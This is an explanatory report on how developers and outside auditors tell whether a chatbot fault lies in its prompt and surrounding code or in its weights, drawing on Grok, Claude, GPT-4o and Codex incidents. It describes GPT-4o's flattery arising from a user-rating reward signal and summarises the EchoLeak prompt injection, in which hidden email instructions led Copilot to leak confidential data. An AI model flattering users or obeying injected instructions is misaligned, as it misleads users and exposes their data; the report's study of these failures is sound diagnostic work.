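xAI reported several steps. It deleted the appended instructions, removed the deprecated code and "refactored the entire system", which means that it reorganised the code around the chatbot. It said it would publish the new system prompt. It also added "observability systems", or tools for monitoring what the software is doing, and further processes for checking changes before release.

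Deleting only the eleven lines would have been close to a rollback, because Grok had run without them until 11 PM on 7 July. Refactoring the system made the repair a forward fix, because users would now be using code that had never run before. There was good reason to refactor, since the old structure had let retired text reach the model unnoticed, but a test for the old fault would not necessarily find new faults in the refactored code.

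xAI said it checked for that old fault by running further end-to-end evaluations, which test the whole chatbot and not just the model. These included simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. This was a sensible test, and xAI wrote that it confirmed the issue was resolved. xAI did not say how many threads it simulated, how often it repeated each one, or whether the testers tried new provocations.

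It is also unclear exactly what the test covered. If the filter that xAI announced on 8 July was still running, the results might have been acceptable only because the filter blocked the same text that the model was still producing. The model may have changed too. Czopek reports that Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, while @grok was offline. In its explanation, xAI did not name the model behind the chatbot before or after the incident. If xAI switched models in between, the return to service had the same ambiguity as Gemini's, because the weights and the configuration changed together.

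Grok 4 would have been poorly documented evidence in any case, because xAI released it without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

The new prompts show that xAI did not regard the published line as the cause. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, they again encouraged politically incorrect claims, but now only if the claims rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". xAI also restored some of the missing caution by instructing Grok to assume bias in posts from X users as well as in the media. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok 4's prompt allowed such claims after xAI had removed the permission from Grok 3's. Bringing the line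 back was reasonable if the ablations had shown that it was not the cause. But xAI published no result for it, and within days it had to correct other faults in Grok 4.

### The promises of May

xAI had been through a smaller version of this two months earlier. On 14 May 2025 Grok began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. When a user asked about a baseball player's pay, for instance, the reply discussed attacks on white farmers and did not mention baseball. The behaviour stopped within hours.

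The oddness of the replies helped outsiders locate the fault. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that someone was probably adding text to every request. He argued that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* also quotes Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who pointed to the system prompt too but thought botched fine-tuning was possible. Outsiders lacked that clue in July, because the hateful replies mostly suited the threads they appeared in.

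Late the next day xAI confirmed the main theory, writing that at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific answer on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that xAI did not say who was responsible. In a similar change that February, an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI reversed the instruction after users found it.

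xAI made three promises in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. July tested all of them.

xAI did publish Grok's system prompt, so outsiders could read the 6 July rewrite almost at once. But the published prompt did not include the text that xAI later blamed.

xAI's promise about review responded to the failure in May, when an employee bypassed the company's code review. In July, by xAI's account, an engineer changed other code and the prompt changed as a side effect. A reviewer who checked only edits to the prompt would have missed this. A reviewer of the code might have caught it, but only by noticing that the update would revive old instructions. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update.

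CNBC Africa quoted xAI at the time as saying the monitoring team was meant for incidents "not caught by automated systems". The faulty code went live at 11 PM, and xAI first observed bad replies on "the morning" of 8 July. It disabled Grok at 3:13 PM, at least three hours later, citing "increased abusive usage". A team watching at night should arguably have been quicker, although nobody outside xAI knows how many bad replies Grok posted before dawn.

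Testing before release was supposed to come ahead of all these controls. In its July explanation, xAI said it first evaluates a new model by itself, then connects it to @grok and tests the combination, including the system prompt, against the range of personas found on X. This procedure is thorough for a new model, but the fault came from an update to the surrounding code, and xAI did not say whether such an update triggers the second stage. Either the tests missed the problem, or the update reached users without them.

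In a letter of 21 July, members of Congress asked xAI to explain by 11 August what tests Grok's updates undergo, whether the July update had followed the usual process, and whether anyone had seen signs of antisemitism beforehand. They also asked what the "additional checks and measures" promised in May had been. A report on the May incident, *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, had already called those checks "unspecified". In July, xAI described its new pre-release processes in no more detail.

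## How a developer traces a fault to configuration or to weights

xAI said that it had ablated Grok's prompt, but it published no results. Anthropic and OpenAI have described some of their own investigations more fully. Between them they have used most of the tests open to a developer that can inspect its change history, its logs and its weights. The table lists six such tests. A developer would usually start at the top, because the early tests are cheap and narrow the search for the later ones.

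| Test | Result that points to configuration | Result that points to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Match the onset to the change log | The fault began soon after a configuration change | The fault began as new weights went live |
| Compare checksums of the weights | The weights are identical before and after the onset | The weights differ |
| Replay logged conversations | With the weights fixed, the fault comes and goes with the configuration | With the configuration fixed, the fault comes and goes with the weights |
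| Undo one change at a time | Undoing a configuration change removes the fault | Only the old weights remove the fault |
| Ablate lines of the prompt | The fault disappears along with a particular line | The fault remains whichever lines are missing |
| Compare surfaces that share the weights | The fault appears on some surfaces only | The fault appears on all of them |

Every one of these results can mislead.

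### Matching the onset to the change log

This test depends on knowing when the fault began, and users' complaints are often the only clue. They can be a late clue, as in Anthropic's routing fault of 2025. When the fault began on 5 August, only 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong servers, and Anthropic could not distinguish the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong place. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period sent at least one message that reached the wrong kind of server.

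Complaints jumped on 29 August. An engineer who searched the change log for that date would have found the load-balancing change, and reversing it would probably have brought the share of affected requests back down to around 0.8%. Most of the complaints would have stopped, but the bug from 5 August would have remained. Anthropic admitted that it did not immediately connect even the load-balancing change to the jump.

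Two other faults were active by then. One made the servers assign high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. The other, in the sampling code, could drop the most probable token. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random deterioration.

The change log may also list too many changes for a developer to tell which one caused the fault. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast the developers of five coding agents change the *harness*, the software that gives the model its prompts, runs its tools and manages the conversation. OpenAI's Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week and 13 code changes a day. At that rate, if a developer can date the fault's onset only to within a week, about 90 changes could have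 caused it.

Developers sometimes release new weights and a new configuration together. Anthropic added its length limits to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April 2026, the same day it released Claude Opus 4.7. The limits were meant to make that model less wordy. A user who found the new model worse at coding that week had as much reason to suspect the weights as the prompt.

Gradual rollouts make it harder to tell when a fault began and ended. OpenAI's GPT-4o update took two days to reach everyone, so users encountered the fault at different times. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a September 2025 notice that listed the routing fault as resolved and gave 4 September as its last day. According to Anthropic's later post-mortem, the rollout of the fix finished on 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud, and on 18 September on Amazon's. Someone who relied on the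 notice might have blamed a new cause for the few bad replies that the old fault was still producing.

### Checking that the weights are the same

To rule out a change to the weights, a developer can use a checksum, a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. If one number in the file changes, a modern checksum will almost certainly change. The developer computes the checksum of the weights on each server and compares the result with the value it stored at the model's release. This is better evidence than a deployment record, which shows only what the developer meant to install.

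Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions a checksum in its post-mortems. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had immediately confirmed that its API and inference layer (the software that runs the model) were unaffected, but it did not explain how it had confirmed this.

A mismatch can occur when nothing is wrong. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and a developer that stores the weights in a different format for each kind would need a reference value for each format. A deliberate update also produces a mismatch. The new weights may then have caused the fault, but the configuration may have changed on the same day and could also be the cause.

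A developer can easily read too much into matching checksums. During the sampling fault of August 2025, for example, checksums of the weights would have matched throughout, even though the arithmetic applied to the weights' output was wrong. Anthropic's models calculated the probabilities of tokens with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some steps to 32 bits. The two sets of steps could give different results for which token was the most probable, so that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic's rewrite exposed a deeper bug in an operation that quickly approximates which tokens are the most probable. For some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together), the operation returned completely wrong results.

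The product may contain other trained models, such as the rewriter that insiders described in Gemini, and each needs its own checksum. Even if a checksum matches, the weights may still have the tendency behind the fault.

### Replaying logged conversations

The developer replays conversations in which the fault occurred, changing only the configuration or only the weights. The developer has to run each combination repeatedly to measure how often the fault appears.

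A fairly large replay can miss a rare fault. In early August 2025, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. At that rate, 100 independent requests would have had about a 45% chance of missing the fault. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too. Some users therefore saw bad replies repeatedly, while others, and Anthropic's own testers, saw none.

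The compiler bug was even harder to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result depended on which operations ran before or after the faulty one and on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually isolated the error in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. This is about the strongest evidence for a configuration fault in any of these cases, because the code tested a single mathematical operation and did not depend on what a model had learned.

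Even so, Anthropic could confirm that the bug had affected only Claude Haiku 3.5. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back that model's code as a precaution. For Opus 3, it relied on users' reports that matched the symptoms. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's running log of the incident, added Opus 3 on 12 September, eight days after the rollback for Haiku.

A replay can also fail to reproduce a fault because it lacks context. The Claude Code bug of March 2026, which deleted the model's earlier reasoning, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. After the idle period, the software kept only the latest block of reasoning at every turn, so the model continued without any record of why it had made its earlier edits. An engineer who copied the user's last message into a new session would have got a good answer.

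Two unrelated experiments hid the bug further. One changed how messages queued on the server and ran only for Anthropic's staff. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning. This suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed the bug even when testing the public version. The faulty change had already passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

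Privacy rules limit what a developer can replay. In 2025, Anthropic's internal controls restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. OpenAI had a similar shortage of examples that autumn, when users complained that Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team rebuilt the tool's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation through every system involved, including the hardware that ran the model. The team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. It traced reports of the model switching languages mid-sentence to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

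Standard evaluations are a poor substitute for real conversations. Before August 2025 Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups, but none of these caught the three faults in time. The scores were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so it could presumably still pass a test that checked only the final result. Anthropic has since written evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and promised to run evaluations continuously on the live system, where a routing fault would show up.

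### Undoing one change at a time

A developer who has a set of conversations that reproduces the fault can undo recent changes one by one. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran a similar controlled experiment. They installed one model on their own server, so that nobody could update it, and ran it with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Each release attempted 50 real bug reports from open-source software twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

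The share of bugs that the agent fixed did not improve significantly over the 35 releases, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Quality also rose and fell between releases. The weights were fixed, so they could not have caused the drops or the extra token and tool use. Drops were most often associated with changes to the part of the harness that communicates with the model and the part that manages its context. Claude Code's reasoning bug was also in context management. The project's automated checks missed every specific loss of quality that the researchers documented.

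The comparison between any two releases is less reliable than the overall trend. Each release had 100 runs, so if it fixed about half the bugs, its score would typically vary by around five percentage points by chance. A loss like the one from Claude Code's length limits would be too small to distinguish from chance. The tests also covered only one model and one agent. The study still supports its title. The researchers observe that users who notice a decline after an update usually blame the model, although it is the harness that changes several times a week.

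Faults are harder to trace in a live product because many changes are active at once. The Codex team began by removing more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn pieces of code on or off. Testing every combination of 60 switches would take 2⁶⁰ experiments, more than a billion billion, so simplifying the product was the only realistic way to isolate a cause. The team also moved all OpenAI staff to the setup customers used.

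It then tested one layer at a time:

- It ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slight problems on some older machines, which it removed.
- It ran them on every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards and found no loss of quality.
- It tested two months of changes to the prompt and found that they had not caused a decline.
- It compared the exact tokens that several months' versions of the API had sent to the model. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the description of the tools, which it judged harmless.

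The team found several small faults and concluded that there was no single large one. Users' habits had also changed, with more sessions running long enough for Codex to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that results got worse each time this happened.

This search of the configuration was unusually thorough, but it largely left out the weights. Complaints had increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5-Codex. Running the old and new models in the same harness would have been an obvious test, but Tibo reports no such comparison. Two of the team's findings were about learned behaviour: the model sometimes deleted and recreated a file after a failed edit, and it retried slow tasks with increasingly long time limits. OpenAI planned to correct both partly by improving its models.

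The search of the configuration may also have been incomplete. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch describes a fault caused by security code that ran before the main program started. The fault first shipped in version 0.43.0 on 1 October 2025, and johnzfitch reported it on 8 January 2026, with a cause and a way to reproduce it. This account comes from the person who found the bug, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, OpenAI's evaluations covered the faulty version but did not expose the fault, presumably because their tasks did not depend on whatever the security code disturbed.

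Undoing changes one at a time also gives the wrong answer when changes interact. If either of two changes is enough to cause a fault, undoing only one leaves the fault in place, so each looks harmless when tested alone. If the fault occurs only when both are present, undoing either one removes it, and the developer may blame whichever it tried first. Fixes made close together are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic rolled back the server settings on 2 September 2025 and began to repair both routing and sampling two days later, so no one could tell from a fall in complaints that week how much harm each fault had done.

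### Ablating the prompt

Ablation applies the same idea to the lines of a prompt. Anthropic ablated Claude Code's prompt using a broader set of evaluations than it had used before the release, and one of them showed the 3% loss from the length limits in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The result for the older model matters most. Opus 4.7 reached users on the same day as the limits, so if only its performance had dropped, the new weights could have been the cause. But the instruction also harmed Opus 4.6, which had been in Claude Code since February. Because the same line caused the same drop in both models, the prompt is a much better explanation than the weights.

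Anthropic did not name the evaluation, give a margin of error or say how many other evaluations showed no loss. When a developer runs enough evaluations, one may show a 3% drop by chance. Chance is less likely here because both models' scores dropped, although both scores came from the same evaluation and its peculiarities may have affected both. Anthropic also wrote that the instruction caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same line could do less or more harm in a different prompt.

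### Comparing surfaces that share the weights

If the same weights work well on one surface and badly on another, the likely cause is a difference between the surfaces. At its worst, the 2025 routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The server-settings and sampling faults affected neither platform. A fault in Sonnet 4's weights should have appeared on Bedrock and Vertex AI too. In April 2026, the API worked well but Claude Code did not, so the developer looked for the fault in the product around the model.

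Such a comparison is less reliable the more the surfaces differ. People may use them differently, as with Grok's public and private versions, and a weakness in the weights that appears in a day-long coding session may not appear in short API tasks. A developer's staff may also use a different build from its customers, in which case their good results are weak evidence about the public product. Anthropic's staff used a version for testing new features, and after the spring faults the company promised that more of them would use the public version.

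### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattery in GPT-4o was a fault in the weights, but many people first attributed it to the system prompt. Willison obtained the prompt from before and after OpenAI's emergency edit. The old version included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had already blamed the system message, and the old wording seemed to explain the flattery very well.

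Observers pointed out that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer than the model had been flattering people. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase was not the cause and that the edit was a temporary workaround. A prompt edit can quickly suppress a fault that came from training, so its success is weak evidence that the prompt caused the fault.

The onset did match the release of new weights on 24 and 25 April, and OpenAI explained how the training could have produced the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

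OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements to support it. It had tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in a single model. A developer can delete a line from a prompt in seconds but cannot remove one adjustment from finished weights, so to isolate each one's effect, OpenAI would have had to train further versions, each without one of the adjustments. It did not report doing so. This is why its wording was tentative ("may have played a part"), while Anthropic could identify a particular instruction and give a figure for its effect.

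The return to the old model did not isolate the cause either, because OpenAI had edited the prompt before starting the rollback. Users who found ChatGPT more balanced by the middle of the week were seeing old weights with a new prompt. There is still a good case that the weights caused the fault, because the timing fits, the main rival explanation failed and the mechanism is plausible. But that case is circumstantial. It lacks controlled comparisons like those Anthropic made, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the old and new weights under the same prompt.

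OpenAI's tests before release would not have shown whether the fault lay in the configuration or the weights, because no test that could block a release measured flattery. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less detailed than the one that followed a few days later. In it, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to refine both training techniques and system prompts, which left the source of the fault rather unclear.

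### A habit that a prompt seemed to explain

A year later, OpenAI traced another fault to training. The problem, described in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), was trivial. OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.4's habit of mentioning goblins and found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which added a playful system prompt. These users received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in a Nerdy response as in any other. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The logic of both ablation and rollback would identify the prompt as the cause.

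But a third of the mentions had come from responses without that prompt. OpenAI examined the reward signal it had used to train the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal scored answers containing creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI then measured how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The model had learned the habit under the Nerdy prompt and carried it over to other prompts.

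GPT-5.5 provided a further check, since it launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and some of its training data contained the creature words. OpenAI again used a prompt as a stopgap, adding an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins.

This is better evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, although it is still weaker than training a second model without the suspect reward. It also shows the limits of ablation. The Nerdy prompt made the habit far more frequent, but the change that had created the habit was in the weights, so removing the prompt only made it rarer. A developer that tested with the prompt on and off, but never examined what remained when it was off, would have stopped before finding that change.

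### Records that an investigation needs

All of these tests depend on records that the developer has to collect before anything goes wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators need. It borrows from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. It divides the causes into three kinds. *System factors* are features of the AI system, including its training data, learning methods, system prompt and surrounding code. *Contextual factors* include an unclear request, a broken tool or a malicious web page. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term does not imply that the system has a human-like mind.

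System factors include both the weights and most of the configuration, so investigators cannot tell from that label alone where a fault lies. They need detailed records to locate it. The table shows the main records that Ezell and colleagues list and how each helps locate a fault.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Everything that entered and left the model, including system prompts and retrieved text | Replaying conversations and ablating the prompt |
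| Inputs and outputs of every other component, such as filters | Finding the step at which the text went wrong |
| The model's written reasoning | Suggesting what the model overlooked or misread, though it may not reflect how the model reached its answer |
| Exact model and system version, temperature and random seeds | Repeating a run under the same conditions |
| Change logs for training data, feedback, learning methods and surrounding code | Matching the onset to a change in either layer |
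| Versions, states and errors of tools | Distinguishing a broken tool from a faulty model |

Random seeds, which let software repeat the same sequence of random choices, would not have been enough to reproduce Anthropic's compiler bug, because its results changed with batch sizes and debugging tools. Ezell and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. For severe incidents, they want investigators to have access to the surrounding code, and perhaps the model's internals, in the runtime environment where the incident occurred.

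EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why tracing a fault requires internal records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused the assistant to reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public advisories show that the software around the model failed to block the malicious text and the resulting leak, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as foreign and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and any written reasoning. They would also need the change log for Copilot's defences to judge whether the repair was adequate.

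Most of these records stay inside the company, and Ezell and colleagues point out that it has little incentive to share unwelcome findings. There is also no agreed standard for analysing the records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

Even the developer may no longer have the records. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. On the 30-day schedule, the first misrouted requests, from 5 August 2025, would have been due for deletion on 4 September, the day Anthropic deployed the routing fix. The Codex fault that a user reported in January 2026 had been live for 99 days. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer some business customers agreements to store no conversations by default, so the developer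 might have nothing to replay if a fault appeared only in those customers' work.

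## What outsiders can check without access to the weights

Journalists and researchers outside a company can send requests to the product, read any prompts the developer publishes, and compare the product's behavior across surfaces or dates, but they cannot compute a checksum, replay a logged conversation or undo a change. They can often show that a product changed, roughly when, and on which surface. Showing whether the developer changed the weights or the configuration is much harder.

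### Rerunning Grok's old prompts

In September 2025 The New York Times published a reconstruction of how Grok's politics had shifted. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They ran the questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. The study covered thousands of answers, according to New England Public Media (2025). The repetition matters because Grok's replies to the same question vary, which makes it hard to trace a single reply to a particular instruction, as MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* pointed out during the July incident.

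By the 11 July version of the prompt, more than half of the answers to the 41 questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData quotes the passage).

Individual answers changed a good deal. When asked which political side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. The direction of change also varied. The heise online article *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days.

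If the API served the same weights in every run, only the prompts could have caused these differences. The study is therefore good evidence that a few lines of text can shift a model's political answers without retraining. The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which does not include the editorial instructions. Its answers were more neutral, much like those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

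A third of the answers moved left. Few people reading xAI's new instructions would have predicted that shift on abortion, so outsiders have to run a published prompt to learn what it does.

But the reporters tested prompts on an API model, while the live chatbot on X also received the thread above the question and search results. The chatbot's weights may have changed too, since xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July. Rerunning old prompts on one API model can't show how much of that summer's shift came from new weights.

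The method also works only if the published prompts are the ones in use. The lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts were missing from its repository, so a test of the published prompt for 8 July would have left out the alleged cause.

### One model name, two interfaces

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) tested live chatbot products by asking them to rate a passage's scientific reliability from 0 to 100. The passage argued that people evolved to protect the gene pool of their ethnic group and that migration erodes this benefit, a view that mainstream evolutionary biology rejects. The study also used two control statements to check whether the models could rate simpler claims. One summarised natural selection, and the other claimed that children inherit muscles their parents built through exercise. Every model rated both controls correctly.

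The researchers took four snapshots between October 2025 and February 2026. They ran each condition 20 to 30 times through each developer's API, at temperature zero. They tested the free web versions by hand, using two accounts per model and a new chat for every run. The table gives the mean scores for two Grok models.

| Dates | Model | API | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October–3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
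| 8–11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| 23–24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| 14–15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |

In the first snapshot, Grok 4's web scores ranged from 10 to 92. Within two weeks they had narrowed to between 70 and 75, while the mean API score had not changed. xAI documented no change, but on 7 November Musk reposted a claim, attributed to sources inside xAI, that the company had updated Grok's system prompts. The obvious explanation is that xAI changed the web version's configuration but not the weights.

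xAI may instead have begun sending web requests for Grok 4 to Grok 4 Fast, which it offers as a separate model. The study's figures also fit this explanation. Later in November, Grok 4 Fast scored exactly 70 in all 20 API runs, so the switch would have raised the web scores to about 70 and stopped them varying, while Grok 4's API scores stayed the same. Users would have received different weights under the same name. Musk's repost is evidence for the prompt explanation, but only second-hand. Scarso and colleagues list routing among the possible causes and say they do not know what happened.

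The 69.5-point gap in February needs similar care. Thirteen of the 15 web replies were zero and the other two were 40 and 42, so the mean of 5.5 represents neither group well. In one run Grok answered 40 and then added a 0. The researchers interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgement, which is reasonable because two other Grok modes on the same website never returned a zero and averaged 19.0 and 33.7. The bare zeros could come from a fault in the web software, with the weights unchanged, or from a different model behind the same name.

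Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the passage in all 15 runs on the web, but rated it 25 every time through the API. A web system prompt could easily explain the difference, although the researchers had no way to confirm this.

The study used one target claim and required a bare number as the answer, so its results may not extend to other subjects or to ordinary conversation. The web samples were small. The API ran at temperature zero, while the web versions used settings the researchers could not see, so the spread of their scores is hard to compare. The researchers inferred, but did not confirm, that configuration was the cause.

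Scarso and colleagues go further and conclude that a chatbot's stance on such claims results from deployment configuration and is not a stable property of the model. Their API results are evidence against the strong form of this conclusion. In the same November snapshot, Grok 4 averaged 24.2 and Grok 4 Fast 70.0 through the same company's API. The two models presumably have different weights, which may well account for much of the difference.

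### Statistical tests of model identity

Scarso and colleagues first tried to reach the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. They stopped using it after finding that scores differed by up to 10 points from those obtained through the developers' own APIs. Other researchers have built formal tests to check whether a provider is serving the model a customer paid for.

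Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed the best-known one. An auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies from each, and checks whether the two sets could have come from the same source. The test counts the positions at which two replies contain the same character. Suppose that two replies from the trusted copy match at 30 positions on average, that two replies from the service also match at 30, but that one reply from each matches at only 22. The test adds the two averages within the groups and subtracts twice the average between them:

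30 + 30 − (2 × 22) = 16

If the sources were identical, the result would be close to zero. To find out whether 16 is large, the auditor pools the replies, splits them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these splits give 16 or more, the auditor rejects the idea that the sources are identical.

With an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as watermarking or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those produced by the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

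A provider may also replace the model for only some requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look for this by asking a service for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. Suppose that 5% of the genuine model's answers look untypical, compared with 65% of a known substitute's, and that 23% of the service's answers do. The estimated share of requests that went to the substitute is then:

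(0.23 − 0.05) ÷ (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.30

If the auditor doesn't know which substitute the provider used, they can conclude from the same 23% only that the share is at least 19%. In tests on commercial models whose answers differed enough, the method detected a 30% share 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%.

An auditor of a closed product usually has no trusted copy of the weights. When auditing a reseller of GPT or Claude, the auditor can compare the product's replies with those from the developer's official API. If the developer is under suspicion, however, the API is not an independent reference, and the auditor may have nothing better than replies collected from the same product before the incident.

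### Why a changed output does not reveal the layer

These tests check for differences in the output. An auditor who finds one still has to work out its cause, which may be unrelated to the weights.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took five small open models, kept the weights and sampling fixed, and added one of three system messages: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They then ran four tests of model identity. Since the weights never changed, every report of a different model was false.

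| Test | What it compares | False reports out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Characters in the replies | 10 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | How highly the trusted model ranks the words of each reply | 8 |
| LLMmap, adapted | The meaning of the replies, converted to numbers | 3 |
| AgentProv | Which of several equivalent tools the model chooses | 1 |

A single space was enough to make Model Equality Testing report a different model in three of five cases. The test worked as intended, since Gao and colleagues designed it to detect any difference in the output, but such a result does not by itself show that the weights differ.

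The size of the difference doesn't show whether it comes from the weights or the configuration. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity could have used different weights, lower precision or unusual sampling settings, and the score can't distinguish between these. Quantization is also hard to classify as a change to the weights or the configuration, because it changes the stored numbers without any new training.

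Honest providers of the same model often give different outputs because their configurations differ. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and their test flagged 14, which they attribute to quantization and low-level serving code. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this variety the central obstacle to auditing and tries to overcome it by looking for replies that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. Competing tests that had to tolerate the same range of legitimate configurations had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. To avoid accusing honest providers, an auditor has to allow for ordinary variation in configuration, which requires a better test or far more data.

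Some researchers handle the problem by including the configuration in their definitions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) counts an alarm as false only when the claimed model is running "under the reference configuration". *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) formally defines its task as detecting changes to a model's parameters, but its list of changes to detect includes new system prompts, which don't change the parameters. This approach suits customers, who want to know about any change, but it doesn't settle whether a developer is right to claim that only the prompt was at fault.

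AgentProv comes closest to separating changes in the model from changes in its configuration. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar services, and records which one it picks. Models acquire these preferences in training, and a short system prompt rarely alters them. In the main trial, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of models using 1,000 requests per service. If a product's text has changed but its choice of tools has not, an outsider has some reason to suspect the configuration.

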